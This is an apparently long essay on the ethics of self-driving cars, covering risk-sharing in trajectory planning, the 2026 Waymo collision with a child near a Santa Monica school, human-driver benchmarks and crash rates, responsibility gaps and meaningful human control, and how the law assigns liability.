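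One question in the survey involved a 20% chance of the worst harm, and it is reasonable to give that outcome special weight. Risks on the road are usually thousands of times smaller, but the worst-off term ignores probability, so it gives the same weight to a one-in-a-million collision. People who wanted to protect someone from a 20% chance of death did not thereby agree to give such an unlikely collision the same weight.

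Passengers should have only a limited choice of the weights, even though letting each of them choose freely might seem to satisfy the recommendation on user choice. A passenger can reasonably accept more risk for herself or ask for a slower ride, but she cannot consent to a closer pass on a cyclist's behalf. Bonnefon's participants preferred to buy cars that protected their own passengers, and the EU legislation of 2022 forbids putting passengers ahead of people outside the car. A public body that answers to cyclists as well as customers should therefore set the limits and publish the weights.

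### Fragile and well-protected people

A planner that minimises total harm will tend to shift risk towards people who are better able to withstand a collision. If it could detect that one cyclist was wearing a helmet and another was not, it would penalise the one with the helmet for being careful by passing closer to her, since she would probably be hurt less in a crash.

The planner of Geisslinger and colleagues does not treat cyclists differently for wearing helmets, because it distinguishes only between people with and without a vehicle around them. Vehicle weight does affect its decisions, though. A collision changes the speed of a light car more than that of a heavy one, so the model predicts more harm to the light car's driver, which favours giving her more room. That seems fair, because a heavy vehicle also endangers other people. A helmet endangers nobody, so a planner should treat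 cyclists alike whether or not they wear one, even if this slightly increases total harm.

The harm model leaves out age, in line with German law and the advice of ethics committees, so it probably underestimates the risk to older people. An impact that bruises a 25-year-old can break an 80-year-old's hip. Giving older people more room would account for their more severe injuries without treating their lives as worth more. This would fit the recommendation to redress inequalities in vulnerability, but present systems cannot reliably detect age. Developers could avoid this problem by assuming that every pedestrian is frail, though vehicles would then have to travel somewhat more slowly.

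Crash data can also introduce unequal treatment that nobody intended. In the American records, an impact on the driver's side looked worse than one on the passenger's side because the driver's seat is always occupied. A planner using those figures directly would have treated the passenger's side as a better place to hit. Geisslinger and colleagues made the model symmetrical, giving up some statistical accuracy to protect any passenger in the car.

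### Small risks to many people

Suppose a car can pass close to 20 pedestrians on a pavement, giving each a risk of 0.001, or close to one cyclist, giving her a risk of 0.015. The total risk is 0.020 for the pedestrians and 0.015 for the cyclist, so a rule that minimizes total risk puts the risk on the cyclist. She can object that her risk is 15 times any pedestrian's, and no pedestrian would have as strong a complaint.

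The reply is that small risks eventually injure somebody. If cars faced this choice a million times, passing close to the pedestrians would do a third more harm than passing close to the cyclist, and the injured pedestrians would be hurt just as badly as an injured cyclist. This is a strong argument if the same people sometimes cycle and sometimes walk, because everyone can then expect to be safer under the least-total rule. But if the same people always cycle, they bear the extra risk every time and others get the benefit. Equality should count for more in that case, and regulators could check whether this is happening by adding up each group's risk over many journeys.

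The equality term makes a difference here. If the calculation leaves out the car's occupants, the worst-off term and responsibility, the combined planner would pass close to the pedestrians with equal weights. The survey's average weights would give the same result, but only narrowly.

Averaging risk also reduces the weight given to each person's safety in a crowd. On trajectory A, the average risk for the passenger and the cyclist is 0.006. If ten bystanders at no risk are also in view, the average falls to 0.001, although the cyclist is in just as much danger. The costs of delay and discomfort do not fall with it, so the planner gives her safety less weight against the passenger's journey time. Geisslinger and colleagues divide by the number of road users to make costs comparable between scenes. Using a sum instead would avoid this effect, and a ceiling on each person's risk would limit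 it. A full bus presents another difficulty, because the harm model does not account for the number of people in a vehicle.

### Errors in the estimated probabilities

All five rules depend on estimates that may be wrong. Suppose the planner underestimates the cyclist's risk by half on both trajectories. Her true risk is then 0.020 on A and 0.014 on B, which makes the total 0.022 for A and 0.021 for B. Given the true risks, even the least-total rule favours B, but a planner following that rule would still choose A because it only has the estimates.

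Tolksdorf and colleagues found such errors in Wale-Net, the forecasting network that Geisslinger used in his thesis. It often made physically impossible predictions, and its forecasts were overconfident, especially for the first moments. When a forecast required an impossible acceleration, they replaced it with a simpler one that assumed constant speed and rate of turn. Geisslinger reports that the network can assign some probability to a vehicle being outside the area where it can drive, which makes collisions seem less likely than they are. His risk model also leaves out errors in detecting people and in locating the car, and a person the sensors have missed is not counted in any of the formulas.

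Overconfident forecasts are a particular problem when the risk ceiling is low. Suppose the car would hit a cyclist only if she strayed far enough from her predicted path, and the forecast puts the chance of that at 1 in 100,000. If her movement follows a bell curve 25% wider than the forecast's, the true chance is about 1 in 3,000, about 30 times higher. A trajectory that appears to meet the ceiling could then far exceed it.

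Engineers can compare forecasts of people's movements with what people went on to do, and widen the forecasts until events occur about as often as predicted. This works less well for rare movements, which are involved in most serious collisions. Developers can also add a safety margin, but choosing one is also a decision about how to share risk, because giving a cyclist more room means either lengthening the passenger's journey or driving closer to a truck.

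## Due care before danger is visible

A planner's risk calculations don't include a child hidden behind a parked van until she steps out. By then, the car's speed and position largely determine how much braking can help, so her safety depends on how the car drives while the road still looks clear.

Drivers owe due care, the caution that others may fairly demand of them, even before a danger appears. A car can brake within a fifth of a second, as hard as its tyres allow, and still have been going too fast for the place. California's Vehicle Code forbids any speed that is unreasonable for the conditions, even below the posted limit, and hard braking afterwards does not make such a speed lawful.

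### The collision in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 in the morning on 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, published its preliminary findings in March as *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The car had just let a passenger out at a stop sign in front of the school. Now empty, it turned left into a street where five cars were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last car in the queue and crossed quickly between it and the Chevrolet Suburban in front. The Waymo car, travelling at 17 mph, braked and hit her near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

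In a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026), Waymo said its car slowed to under 6 mph before contact, and that its model of a fully attentive human driver predicted contact at about 14 mph. An impact at 14 mph carries more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph, so if both figures are right, the car's quick reaction probably spared the girl a worse injury. The NTSB's preliminary findings include no impact speed, so Waymo is the only source for either figure.

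The first accounts described a double-parked SUV, but the NTSB's video evidence shows a queue at a stop sign. The difference matters because parents often let children out of queued cars outside a school at drop-off time. Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026) reports that police said the girl had crossed outside a crosswalk and away from the crossing guard. This may count against her in assigning blame, but careful drivers slow down near schools because children do such things.

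The speed limit at that spot was 25 mph, but the car had left a 15 mph zone about 12 metres earlier. A car leaving that zone at 15 mph could reach 17 mph within 9 metres by accelerating gently, so these figures don't support the inference in Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* that the car was probably speeding moments before the crash. Still, a driver who speeds up beside a queue of school traffic because a sign permits it may not be taking due care.

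The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, opened its own investigation on 28 January. The agency is examining whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the hour and the children nearby (NHTSA, 2026). The investigation covers school zones "and neighboring areas", so the question still applies after the car leaves the 15 mph zone. It also covers what the car did after the impact and includes an estimated 3,067 vehicles with the same generation of Waymo's system.

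NHTSA asked Waymo how its cars identify school zones, determine the speed limit there, and detect children and groups of children. The published version of Waymo's reply includes the questions but not the answers. The NHTSA and NTSB investigations were both still open in June 2026, according to *Waymo says it built a better benchmark for comparing robotaxis to humans* (2026). *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, a Straits Times article about a separate inquiry, mentions the Santa Monica case but reports no outcome. The NTSB has not named a probable cause, so neither agency has decided whether 17 mph was too fast.

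### Stopping from 17, 15 and 10 mph

The car's stopping distance depended heavily on its approach speed. From 17 mph, it would have needed roughly 5.1 metres to stop, travelling 1.5 metres before braking and 3.6 metres while braking. From 10 mph, it would have needed roughly 2.1 metres. These estimates assume that the car took 0.2 seconds to react and then braked steadily at 8 m/s², though neither figure comes from the investigations.

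On the same assumptions, the car needs 3.2 metres to slow from 17 to 6 mph. It travels another 1.5 metres before braking, so it was about 4.7 metres from the point of impact when it first detected the girl. To hit her at 14 mph, Waymo's hypothetical attentive human driver would have to start braking about a quarter of a second later than the car did, or 0.46 seconds after she appeared. The table uses these reaction times and assumes that she appears at the same distance in every case.

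| Approach speed | Automated car, 0.2 s | Attentive human, 0.46 s |
|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | needs 5.1 m, hits her at 6 mph | needs 7.1 m, hits her at 14 mph |
| 15 mph | needs 4.2 m, stops short | needs 5.9 m, hits her at 10 mph |
| 10 mph | needs 2.1 m, stops short | needs 3.3 m, stops short |

An attentive human driving at 10 mph would therefore have stopped more than a metre short of the girl. The automated car, initially travelling at 17 mph, hit her despite reacting more quickly.

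The automated car would also have stopped before reaching the girl if it had been travelling at 15 mph, the limit in the zone it had just left. This holds whatever reaction time or braking rate is assumed, because steady braking over a given distance takes a fixed amount off the square of the speed. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes off 17² − 6² = 253, and stopping from 15 mph needs only 15² = 225. A slower car would also have arrived later, and the girl might have been clear of it by then, since she had almost reached the car's far side when it hit her.

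These calculations use hindsight. Waymo's speeds are approximate, and nobody could have known that morning that two miles an hour would determine whether the car hit a child. The fair test is what a careful driver would have done with the information available beforehand. The car had been at the school moments earlier and was passing a queue that hid anyone who stepped out of it. If its software did not take those facts into account, its designers need to explain why.

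### How much care is due

No useful speed would guarantee the safety of every hidden child. If a child runs at speed u from a gap d metres to the side of the car's path, she reaches that path after d/u seconds. To stop by then, with the reaction time and braking assumed above, the car can travel at no more than

v = 8 × (d/u − 0.2)

metres per second. For a child running at 3 m/s from a gap 1 metre away, the limit is 2.4 mph. It rises to 8.3 mph if the car passes 2 metres from the queue, so moving over helps as well as slowing down, where the road is wide enough.

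The American judge Learned Hand proposed a way to decide how much care is enough in 1947, in a case about a barge that had broken loose. Someone is careless, on his account, if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size:

B < P × L

Slowing from 17 to 10 mph for 100 metres beside a school adds about 9 seconds to a trip. If an hour of a traveller's time is worth $20, the delay costs about 5 cents. If a serious injury to a child counts as a loss of $1 million, slowing down is worthwhile if it prevents at least one such injury in 20 million passes. The numbers are illustrative, but the precaution costs so little that a very small risk would justify it. In Santa Monica, the car was empty, so slowing down would have delayed no passenger, though it might have held up the traffic behind or the next customer.

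Hand's formula weighs a child's injury against a traveller's time, but it does not account for the fact that the child bears the risk while the traveller saves the 9 seconds. A parent could reasonably demand more caution than the formula requires, especially from a company that profits from each trip. The formula is more persuasive as a minimum, because a driver who fails even this test has put someone else at risk for a benefit smaller than the expected harm.

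### How the attentive-human model works

Waymo (2022) presented a model driver called NIEON in two peer-reviewed papers as a benchmark for comparing its cars with human driving. The name stands for a driver who is not impaired and has their eyes on the conflict. The model estimates when such a driver would respond to a sudden danger, what they would then do, and how badly anyone would be hurt.

The hard part of estimating the response is deciding when to start the clock. If a cyclist drifts gradually towards a car's lane, there is no single moment at which the danger begins. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) describes the solution, which is to start the clock when the first surprising evidence appears and treat the response as evidence building up until the driver acts. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, explain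 how Waymo uses this idea. They call the time from the start to the end of the surprising event the ramp-up time, T, and fit a straight line to data from human drivers who had their eyes on the road:

response time = a + bT

If a were 0.4 seconds and b were 0.5 (both invented values), a driver would respond in 0.5 seconds to a child who bursts out within 0.2 seconds, and in 0.9 seconds to a car that takes a full second to drift out of its lane. Lowering a makes the driver quicker and the test harder. Waymo uses a lower value of a for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for conflicts with vehicles, because people outside vehicles are more likely to be severely injured.

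The model then simulates braking, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps whichever has the best outcome. Kusano and colleagues acknowledge that this overstates how well a human would do, since a human would have to pick a direction without knowing the results. If there is still a collision, the model estimates the probability of a serious injury from the impact. For an adult pedestrian, it counts a serious injury event when that probability reaches 10%. For a child, the threshold is 1.5%, because the injury data did not account for age and a car's front end strikes a child differently.

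Before Waymo runs its cars without a human driver in a new area, it compares its software with this model in thousands of simulated conflicts. The software must have no more collisions and no more serious injury events than the model in each group of similar conflicts, so good results with other cars cannot make up for bad results with pedestrians.

The attentive-human model is a demanding test of reactions. Kusano and colleagues, who all worked for Waymo, point out that no human driver performs at this level, since everybody looks away from the road at times. The Robot Report describes simulations of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. The attentive-human model would have prevented 62% of them and Waymo's system 75%.

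The comparison applies only to what Kusano and colleagues call the responder role, in which a driver has to respond to something surprising that someone else does. It treats the driver's speed on arrival as part of the situation. Waymo's statement about Santa Monica concerned a human "in this same situation", which seems to mean one who was also passing the queue at 17 mph. The comparison therefore leaves out a driver who had slowed to 10 mph, although that driver would have stopped.

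The model also starts from the assumption that the driver is surprised, so it cannot account for the care that avoids surprise. Whether a child between two cars is surprising depends on what the driver expected. A careful driver passing a school at drop-off time half expects one, and so would approach more slowly and probably react faster.

Waymo also uses other methods to judge whether its software is ready, including hazard analysis and simulated deployments, and these may well test the choice of speed. It has since built a new model of human driving. But Waymo offered the 14 mph figure, which concerns reactions, in reply to people asking whether its car should have been going more slowly.

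### Four yardsticks for a machine's driving

The average driver is the lowest standard in use, and Waymo compares well with it. In KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, Riggs, who directs a research initiative on automated vehicles at the University of San Francisco, says that Waymo's cars keep to the speed limit, unlike many people in school zones. He adds that the Santa Monica collision would have been much more severe at a higher speed. But the average includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. We do not accept "most people drive worse" as an excuse from a driver who hits a child, so it is a weak defence for a company.

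The attentive driver is a better standard for emergencies, but it has the gap described above.

The British standard for careful driving also applies before a danger is visible. A person drives without due care if their driving falls below what would be expected of a competent and careful driver. Courts consider the circumstances the driver could be expected to know about and any the driver did know about. By that test, the presence of a school would count in judging how a car drove just after dropping someone off there. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 extends the standard to machines by requiring ministers to issue a statement of safety principles, which must aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government called for evidence on the principles in 2025 and planned to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027.

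The British standard of "careful and competent" driving is vague, and engineers who try to make it precise can leave out anticipation. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), a survey of such attempts, takes "careful" to mean that the model driver perceives risk in time, which could include slowing down for a queue that might hide a child. But it also notes that Waymo's model brakes much like the Japanese driver model that the United Nations used in 2021, with the pressure rising steadily to a maximum. Both models describe how a driver responds to a danger, so a regulator who turned the British standard into another braking test would not be testing anticipation.

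R157, the UN regulation on lane keeping, mostly avoids the issue because it applies to roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. The UN forum responsible for it has been drafting a broader regulation for automated driving systems, with a vote scheduled for June 2026. The broader regulation matters much more for streets with schools on them, and its requirements for how a car drives before a conflict begins matter at least as much as its criteria for judging the braking.

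The most demanding standard is the best performance a machine could achieve. An automated car does not get bored or run late for work, and it can store the opening hours of every school in a city. It could also learn from the whole fleet's data where children tend to step into the road. Requiring all of this at once might keep useful cars off the road, and it would immediately make one company's latest improvement a legal duty for every company. Kusano and colleagues describe a more gradual approach, in which Waymo makes its own targets stricter over time.

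In Santa Monica, though, the two highest standards probably require the same conduct. Driving more slowly past a school takes no new invention, and a careful and competent human could have done it, as could the car. It seems right to hold a machine to at least the standard of a careful and competent human, and to the best achievable performance wherever it can easily do better, such as by reacting in a fifth of a second. A quicker reaction should then add to the safety of a careful approach instead of justifying a faster one.

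### What the crash rates compare

Crash statistics are more realistic than simulated conflicts because they include the speeds that cars and people actually chose. Waymo (2023) compared its cars with human drivers over 7 million driverless miles and found 85% fewer injury crashes and 57% fewer police-reported crashes. IIHS found a 68% reduction in police-reportable crashes over about 50 million miles. This is reassuring support because the insurers who fund IIHS lose money if they underestimate a car's risk.

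HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* reports the company's latest and larger claim, that its cars have 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries than cars driven by people. This doesn't conflict with the 68%, because the two figures measure different things. A car that reacts quickly may avoid most severe crashes but still have many minor ones. But Waymo produced the 95% figure itself, and HeadTopics gives neither the mileage nor the method behind it. On its public data page, Waymo compares its driverless crash rates with human benchmarks for surface streets, excluding freeways.

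Even a large self-driving fleet has driven too few miles to reveal much about its death rate. NHTSA recorded that Waymo's system passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and was adding about two million a week. Waymo has since announced a total of more than 200 million. American drivers are involved in roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet with the same rate would be involved in about 2.4 deaths over 200 million miles, and would have a 9% chance of being involved in none. So a record of no deaths over that distance would be encouraging but not conclusive evidence that a fleet is safer than human drivers.

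All of these comparisons use ordinary drivers as the benchmark, including those who use their phones or have other bad habits at the wheel. They are good evidence that Waymo's cars beat the lowest standard by a wide margin. They provide little evidence about any particular kind of place, because a fleet could do very well overall and still drive too fast past schools, where it spends a small part of its time. NHTSA asked Waymo how often each of its cars had passed through a school zone and how often it had picked up or dropped off passengers in one. NHTSA could use those numbers to calculate a separate crash rate for school zones. To compare that rate with human driving, it would also need to know how people drive in the same zones at the same hours.

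### The complaint of one injured person

Suppose the crash rates are right and robotaxis injure far fewer people than human drivers would. The girl's parents could still complain that a car hit their daughter. Whether the lower injury total is an adequate reply to them depends partly on compensation, which they might deserve either way, but mainly on whether anyone wronged her.

One reply is that the total number of injuries does answer the parents' complaint. Before that morning, nobody knew which child would be hurt, and every child in Santa Monica was safer with cautious robotaxis on the road than with the drivers they replaced. If the city had asked the parents in advance, they would have had good reason to choose the robotaxis for their daughter's sake. Banning the cars because of her injury would lead to more injuries to other children, and more parents would have the same complaint.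 Those children are easy to overlook because nobody can name them and newspapers don't report the injuries they avoided.

This is a strong reply to someone who wants robotaxis off the road, but it depends on the choice being between this fleet and human drivers. The parents may accept the fleet and object only to how fast it passed the queue. In that case, the relevant comparison is with the same cars driving more slowly near schools. Similarly, a hospital with excellent survival rates still owes an explanation to a patient whose surgeon left a swab inside her. It can't answer that she would have done worse at another hospital, because checking for the swab would have taken almost no effort and left other patients no worse off.

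People who judge robotaxis by the total number of injuries can answer that each precaution causes little delay on its own, but the delays add up. If cars slow down for every parked van, bus stop and playground, journeys become much longer and some passengers will go back to driving themselves, which might injure more people than the precautions protect. That could be true of a rule that made robotaxis crawl everywhere, and it is a reason to check how each precaution affects total injuries. It is much less plausible for a rule that slows them for 100 metres beside a school in the half hour before lessons start, which adds 9 seconds to a journey.

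The lower total supports letting these cars on the road, but it does not excuse a risk that the operator could easily have removed. If the car had passed the queue at a careful speed and still hit the girl, her parents could fairly ask for help with her recovery, but they would have no good reason to call the car's makers careless. Because the car was going 17 mph, they are entitled to ask why it was not going more slowly, and to get an answer about that street at that hour instead of an average over 200 million miles.

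## Human control and responsibility when nobody can intervene in time

Someone owes the parents in Santa Monica an explanation of why the car was going 17 mph, but it is not obvious who. The car had no driver, and probably no engineer had chosen a speed for that street at that hour. Once the girl stepped out, no person could have braked in time. Some philosophers conclude that when a learning machine causes harm in this way, there may be no one we can fairly blame.

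### The responsibility-gap argument

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, describes how people ordinarily divide responsibility for a machine. The operator is responsible for the results if the machine works as the manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if it does not. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire unless the candle exploded, in which case its maker is. A machine that keeps learning after it is sold upsets this division, because neither the operator nor the manufacturer knows what it will do.

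Sony sold a robot dog, AIBO, that could learn. In one example, Matthias imagines a version that adjusts its walk by trial and error. Galloping turns out to save battery power, so the robot gallops around the apartment and injures a small child. The parents only switched it on, and nobody at the factory programmed it to gallop.

Step by step, the argument runs as follows:

1. We may fairly blame someone for a harm only if they had control over its cause and could foresee it.
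2. A learned policy acts in ways that its makers did not specify and could not predict.
3. No operator could have stopped the machine in time.
4. The machine itself cannot be to blame.
5. So for some harms, there is nobody we may fairly blame.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer robots*, argues that the same responsibility gap exists in war. He imagines a robot aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are surrendering. The programmers could not predict the choice, and the commanding officer did not make it. Punishing the aircraft would be pointless, because punishment requires something that can suffer. Holding the officer responsible anyway would mean blaming people for "actions over which they had no control". Danaher (2017), in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, quotes this passage as the classic statement of the argument.

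Matthias thinks society cannot do without learning machines and must find new rules for them. But Sparrow thinks it is wrong to use a weapon if nobody can answer for the deaths it causes, partly because grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. The parents of a child hit by a car seem entitled to the same, so his reasoning, if it applies to traffic, would also rule out cars whose harm nobody can answer for.

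### How well the premises hold

Blame requires control and foresight, but the control can come well before the harm. A drunk driver may be unable to steer at the moment of the crash, but we still blame him for drinking when he knew he would drive. Blame is also separate from compensation. Matthias mostly treats moral responsibility and legal liability together, but a law can make a company pay for injuries without proof that anyone was at fault. The injured child's family would then have their costs covered but might still have no explanation.

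The claim that makers cannot predict a learned policy is strongest for machines that keep learning while in use. Matthias points out that such a machine has to make mistakes to improve. A robotaxi company can instead freeze a policy, test it in simulation and release it to the fleet as an update.

Matthias anticipates part of this reply when he says that statistics about a machine's performance are no guarantee against a particular error. But due care has only ever required people to foresee the kind of accident that might happen, not the particular one. The makers of the robot dog could not foresee the gallop, but they knew the dog would change its gait in homes with children, and they could have capped its speed.

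Sparrow compares programmers to parents, who are not responsible for what their children do after leaving home. The comparison understates the company's responsibility, because a company, unlike a parent, can inspect, retrain or recall every copy of its policy. Sparrow also concedes that if a weapon is "autonomous" only in being hard to predict, it resembles long-range artillery, where the officer who orders the shot accepts the risk that shells land in the wrong place. The responsibility gap he describes arises only if the machine really chooses its own targets. A driving policy trained to raise a score its makers chose looks much more like the artillery, so by Sparrow's own reasoning the company that sends the car out remains responsible.

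No operator could have stopped the car in the last second. Matthias describes a similar case, in which a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars. Radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, so we would not blame the technician if the vehicle fell into a hole during a sandstorm. But somebody decides where and how a machine operates. Waymo could have kept its cars to 10 mph beside school queues or routed them down another street at 8:30 in the morning. Nobody on Mars could steer the vehicle instead, but a person can drive a taxi, so a company can answer for its choice to put a driverless one on the road.

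Sometimes everyone will take due care and a child will be hurt anyway, with nobody to blame, as already happens with human drivers. Cases in which many people each controlled a small part of the outcome are more troubling. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, replies to Sparrow that the military chain of command already distributes responsibility for what a weapon does. A company has a hierarchy too, but its managers may never have worked out who answers for what. Suppose its engineers know that a driving policy handles roadworks badly and assume that the operations staff will keep vehicles away from them, while the operations staff assume that the engineers have tested for roadworks. Both groups then have an excuse for a harm that the company could have prevented by organising itself better.

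### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, try to specify what such organisation would have to achieve. Campaigners and governments had called for "meaningful human control" over weapons, but policymakers and designers lacked a detailed theory of what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of when people are responsible for their own actions. In that account, the process that leads to the action must respond to reasons, and it must be the person's own. Someone with agoraphobia may see a good reason to help a stranger in the street and still be unable to go outside, so the process does not respond to that reason. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons, but the reasons are someone else's.

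Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply both ideas to a machine together with the people behind it, which gives two conditions.

**Tracking** requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances and to the facts on which those reasons depend. If those facts had been different, the system would have acted differently. Software that seemed to tell wolves from huskies turned out to be detecting snow in the background of the wolf photographs. A car could go wrong in the same way if it yielded at crosswalks because of the painted stripes and not because of the people. It would behave well while the stripes were visible but fail to yield once the paint wore off. Engineers could detect this problem by deleting the stripes from a simulated street, leaving the pedestrian, and checking whether the car still yields.

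**Tracing** requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and how it may affect the world. The same person must understand that others may rightly hold them to account for it. If programmers know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility to the commanders, and the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon, nobody meets both requirements. The employees in the roadworks example fail in much the same way.

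The person has to understand what the system can do, which is easier than understanding its parameters. An opaque learned policy can meet this requirement if someone has tested it enough to know where it fails. Knowing its average crash rate would not be enough.

The account has limits, some of which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out. A commander who knowingly uses a crude weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it, so control does not make the conduct right. The conditions also leave open whose reasons count and how reliably a system must respond to them. For cars, they suggest that the system should respond to all the rules of traffic and some unwritten conventions, but not to an individual driver's private interpretation of them.

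### Control without a hand on the wheel

Neither condition requires a person to steer. A system can respond to the reasons of legislators or designers who are nowhere near it, and people can control it by changing its surroundings. If a car cannot safely share the road with cyclists, a city can give it a separate lane.

Conversely, a person can be present without having control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe someone whose only task is to press a button by reflex when a light comes on. A safety driver whose alarm sounds too late for her to react has even less influence. A company that names her as the responsible human is using her to absorb blame. Someone else has to meet the tracing condition, and it should be a person who could have changed the car's speed, alarm or route.

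More time does not help if people cannot use it well. After an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018, investigators found that its sensors had first detected her more than five seconds before the impact, while the safety driver was looking at a phone. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. It seems fair to put some blame on the driver, because an attentive one could probably have braked. But Uber had given one person the monotonous job of watching a car when she seldom had to intervene. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that designers must find out whether people are in practice able and motivated to do their part, so Uber is answerable for the job it created.

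Pilots have been proposed as a better model. In a split-second emergency, the pilot should by default defer to the aircraft's collision-avoidance system. The pilot is responsible for checking beforehand that the system will allow him to do what he ought to do, and its designers must make that check reasonably easy. The owner of a car with driver assistance has a similar duty to learn what it cannot handle. A manufacturer that exaggerates the system's abilities makes this duty harder to fulfil.

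Requiring human approval can cause problems even when seconds do not matter. Speedway Media's *Who Gets a Ticket When a Driverless Car Is Pulled Over?* (2026) reports that during a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stopped at intersections with dead traffic lights and waited for remote staff to confirm what to do, which held up traffic across the city. Dave Cortese, a California state senator, has proposed limiting how many cars one remote operator may monitor, according to CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets*. A limit would shorten such waits, but a remote operator still could not react in time to a child stepping into the road, however few cars they monitored.

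### Scoring a manoeuvre against people's reasons

In *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision*, Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) try to build the tracking condition into software. Their example is a car stuck behind a slow cyclist on a narrow road, where overtaking means entering the oncoming lane. A supervising program continually scores the car's behaviour from 0 to 1 by how well it fits the reasons of three people. A policymaker wants the car to stay in its lane, the cyclist wants safety and comfort, and the driver wants to arrive soon.

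Each score stays at 1 until the car exceeds a limit, and then falls as

score = e^(−0.2x)

where x is the excess in metres or seconds. If anyone's score drops below 0.7, the program tells the planner to look for a new trajectory. An excess of about 1.8 is enough, which gives the thresholds in the table.

| Reason | Score is 1 while | Score falls below 0.7 once |
|---|---|---|
| Policymaker: lane rules | the car is on its own side | it is 1.8 m over the centre line |
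| Cyclist: safety | the car is more than 8 m away | it is within 6.2 m |
| Cyclist: comfort | the car has spent under 5 s within 8 m | it has spent 6.8 s there |
| Driver: efficiency | the car has spent under 10 s within 12 m | it has spent 11.8 s there |

The cyclist's overall score is her safety score multiplied by her comfort score, so it can fall below 0.7 sooner than either.

Without the supervisor, the simulated car kept stopping and starting behind the cyclist and took 35 seconds to reach its goal. Its score for lane rules stayed perfect while the driver's score fell to zero. With the supervisor, the driver's score triggered a new plan after 11.5 seconds. The planner normally penalizes the oncoming lane almost as heavily as an obstacle, but it can lower that penalty when it replans. The car overtook the cyclist, returned to its lane and arrived after 18 seconds, by which time all three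 scores had recovered to 1.

Suryana and colleagues state that the trigger detects a conflict but does not resolve it. It also applies the same threshold to a driver's impatience and a cyclist's safety, although these reasons are not equally important. On a road this narrow, any overtaking car comes within 6.2 metres of the cyclist, so no pass could keep her score above 0.7 throughout. The supervisor therefore ended the driver's wait with a manoeuvre that was briefly bad for the cyclist on the supervisor's own scale.

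Choosing the new trajectory is the subject of a companion paper. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, compare four options: passing the cyclist with a small, medium or large gap, or staying behind her. They average each person's score over the whole trajectory and combine the averages as

S = B × (w₁F₁ + w₂F₂ + w₃F₃)

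where F is a person's average score and w is the weight on that person's reasons. B is a balance factor that shrinks as the weights become unequal and reaches zero if someone's weight is zero. It is meant to stop designers from ignoring anyone. But B is the same for all four trajectories, so it cannot change which one wins unless it reduces every score to zero.

With equal weights, the pass with the smallest gap scored highest and staying behind scored lowest. The formula helps explain this odd result. If the car passes 2.5 metres from the cyclist instead of 1 metre, it crosses the centre line by 2 metres instead of half a metre. At that moment her safety score rises only from 0.25 to 0.33, while the score for lane rules falls from 0.90 to 0.67. Her score is already so low when the car is beside her that it barely differs between a comfortable pass and a frightening one. The 8-metre limit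 makes more sense for a car following her than for a car beside her.

Small changes in the weights can also switch the preferred trajectory abruptly, and neither paper establishes which weights are right. Both test a single simple scene, and nobody asked real cyclists, drivers or officials whether they agreed with the car's decision. The method does make the car's priorities open to dispute, because a cyclists' group could read the formula and object to it. An inspector could also work backwards from a car's chosen path to the weights that would justify it, even without access to the company's code. That would help with tracing, since the company could no longer claim that nobody knew its car's priorities.

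### Who answers in law

With driver assistance, the person in the driving seat is still legally the driver, but the manufacturer can also be held responsible. In August 2025, a Miami jury assigned a third of the responsibility for a fatal 2019 crash to Tesla and the rest to the driver, who had been looking for his dropped phone while using the company's Autopilot.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company responsible for how a self-driving car drives. The company must obtain authorisation for the car before it can legally drive itself. The person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge", who cannot be prosecuted for the way the car drives itself but must take over when the car gives due warning. This fits the argument about supervisors who have too little time to intervene, provided the warning is long enough. The Act is not yet fully in force, and British drivers cannot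 rely on this protection until the authorisation scheme starts.

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a driverless Waymo car that had made an illegal U-turn in front of them, but they had nobody to ticket. A spokesman for the state's Department of Motor Vehicles explained in the Los Angeles Times' *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* (2026) that citations had to go to a licensed person. Under state rules in effect since 1 July 2026, police can instead issue a "notice of AV noncompliance" to the manufacturer.

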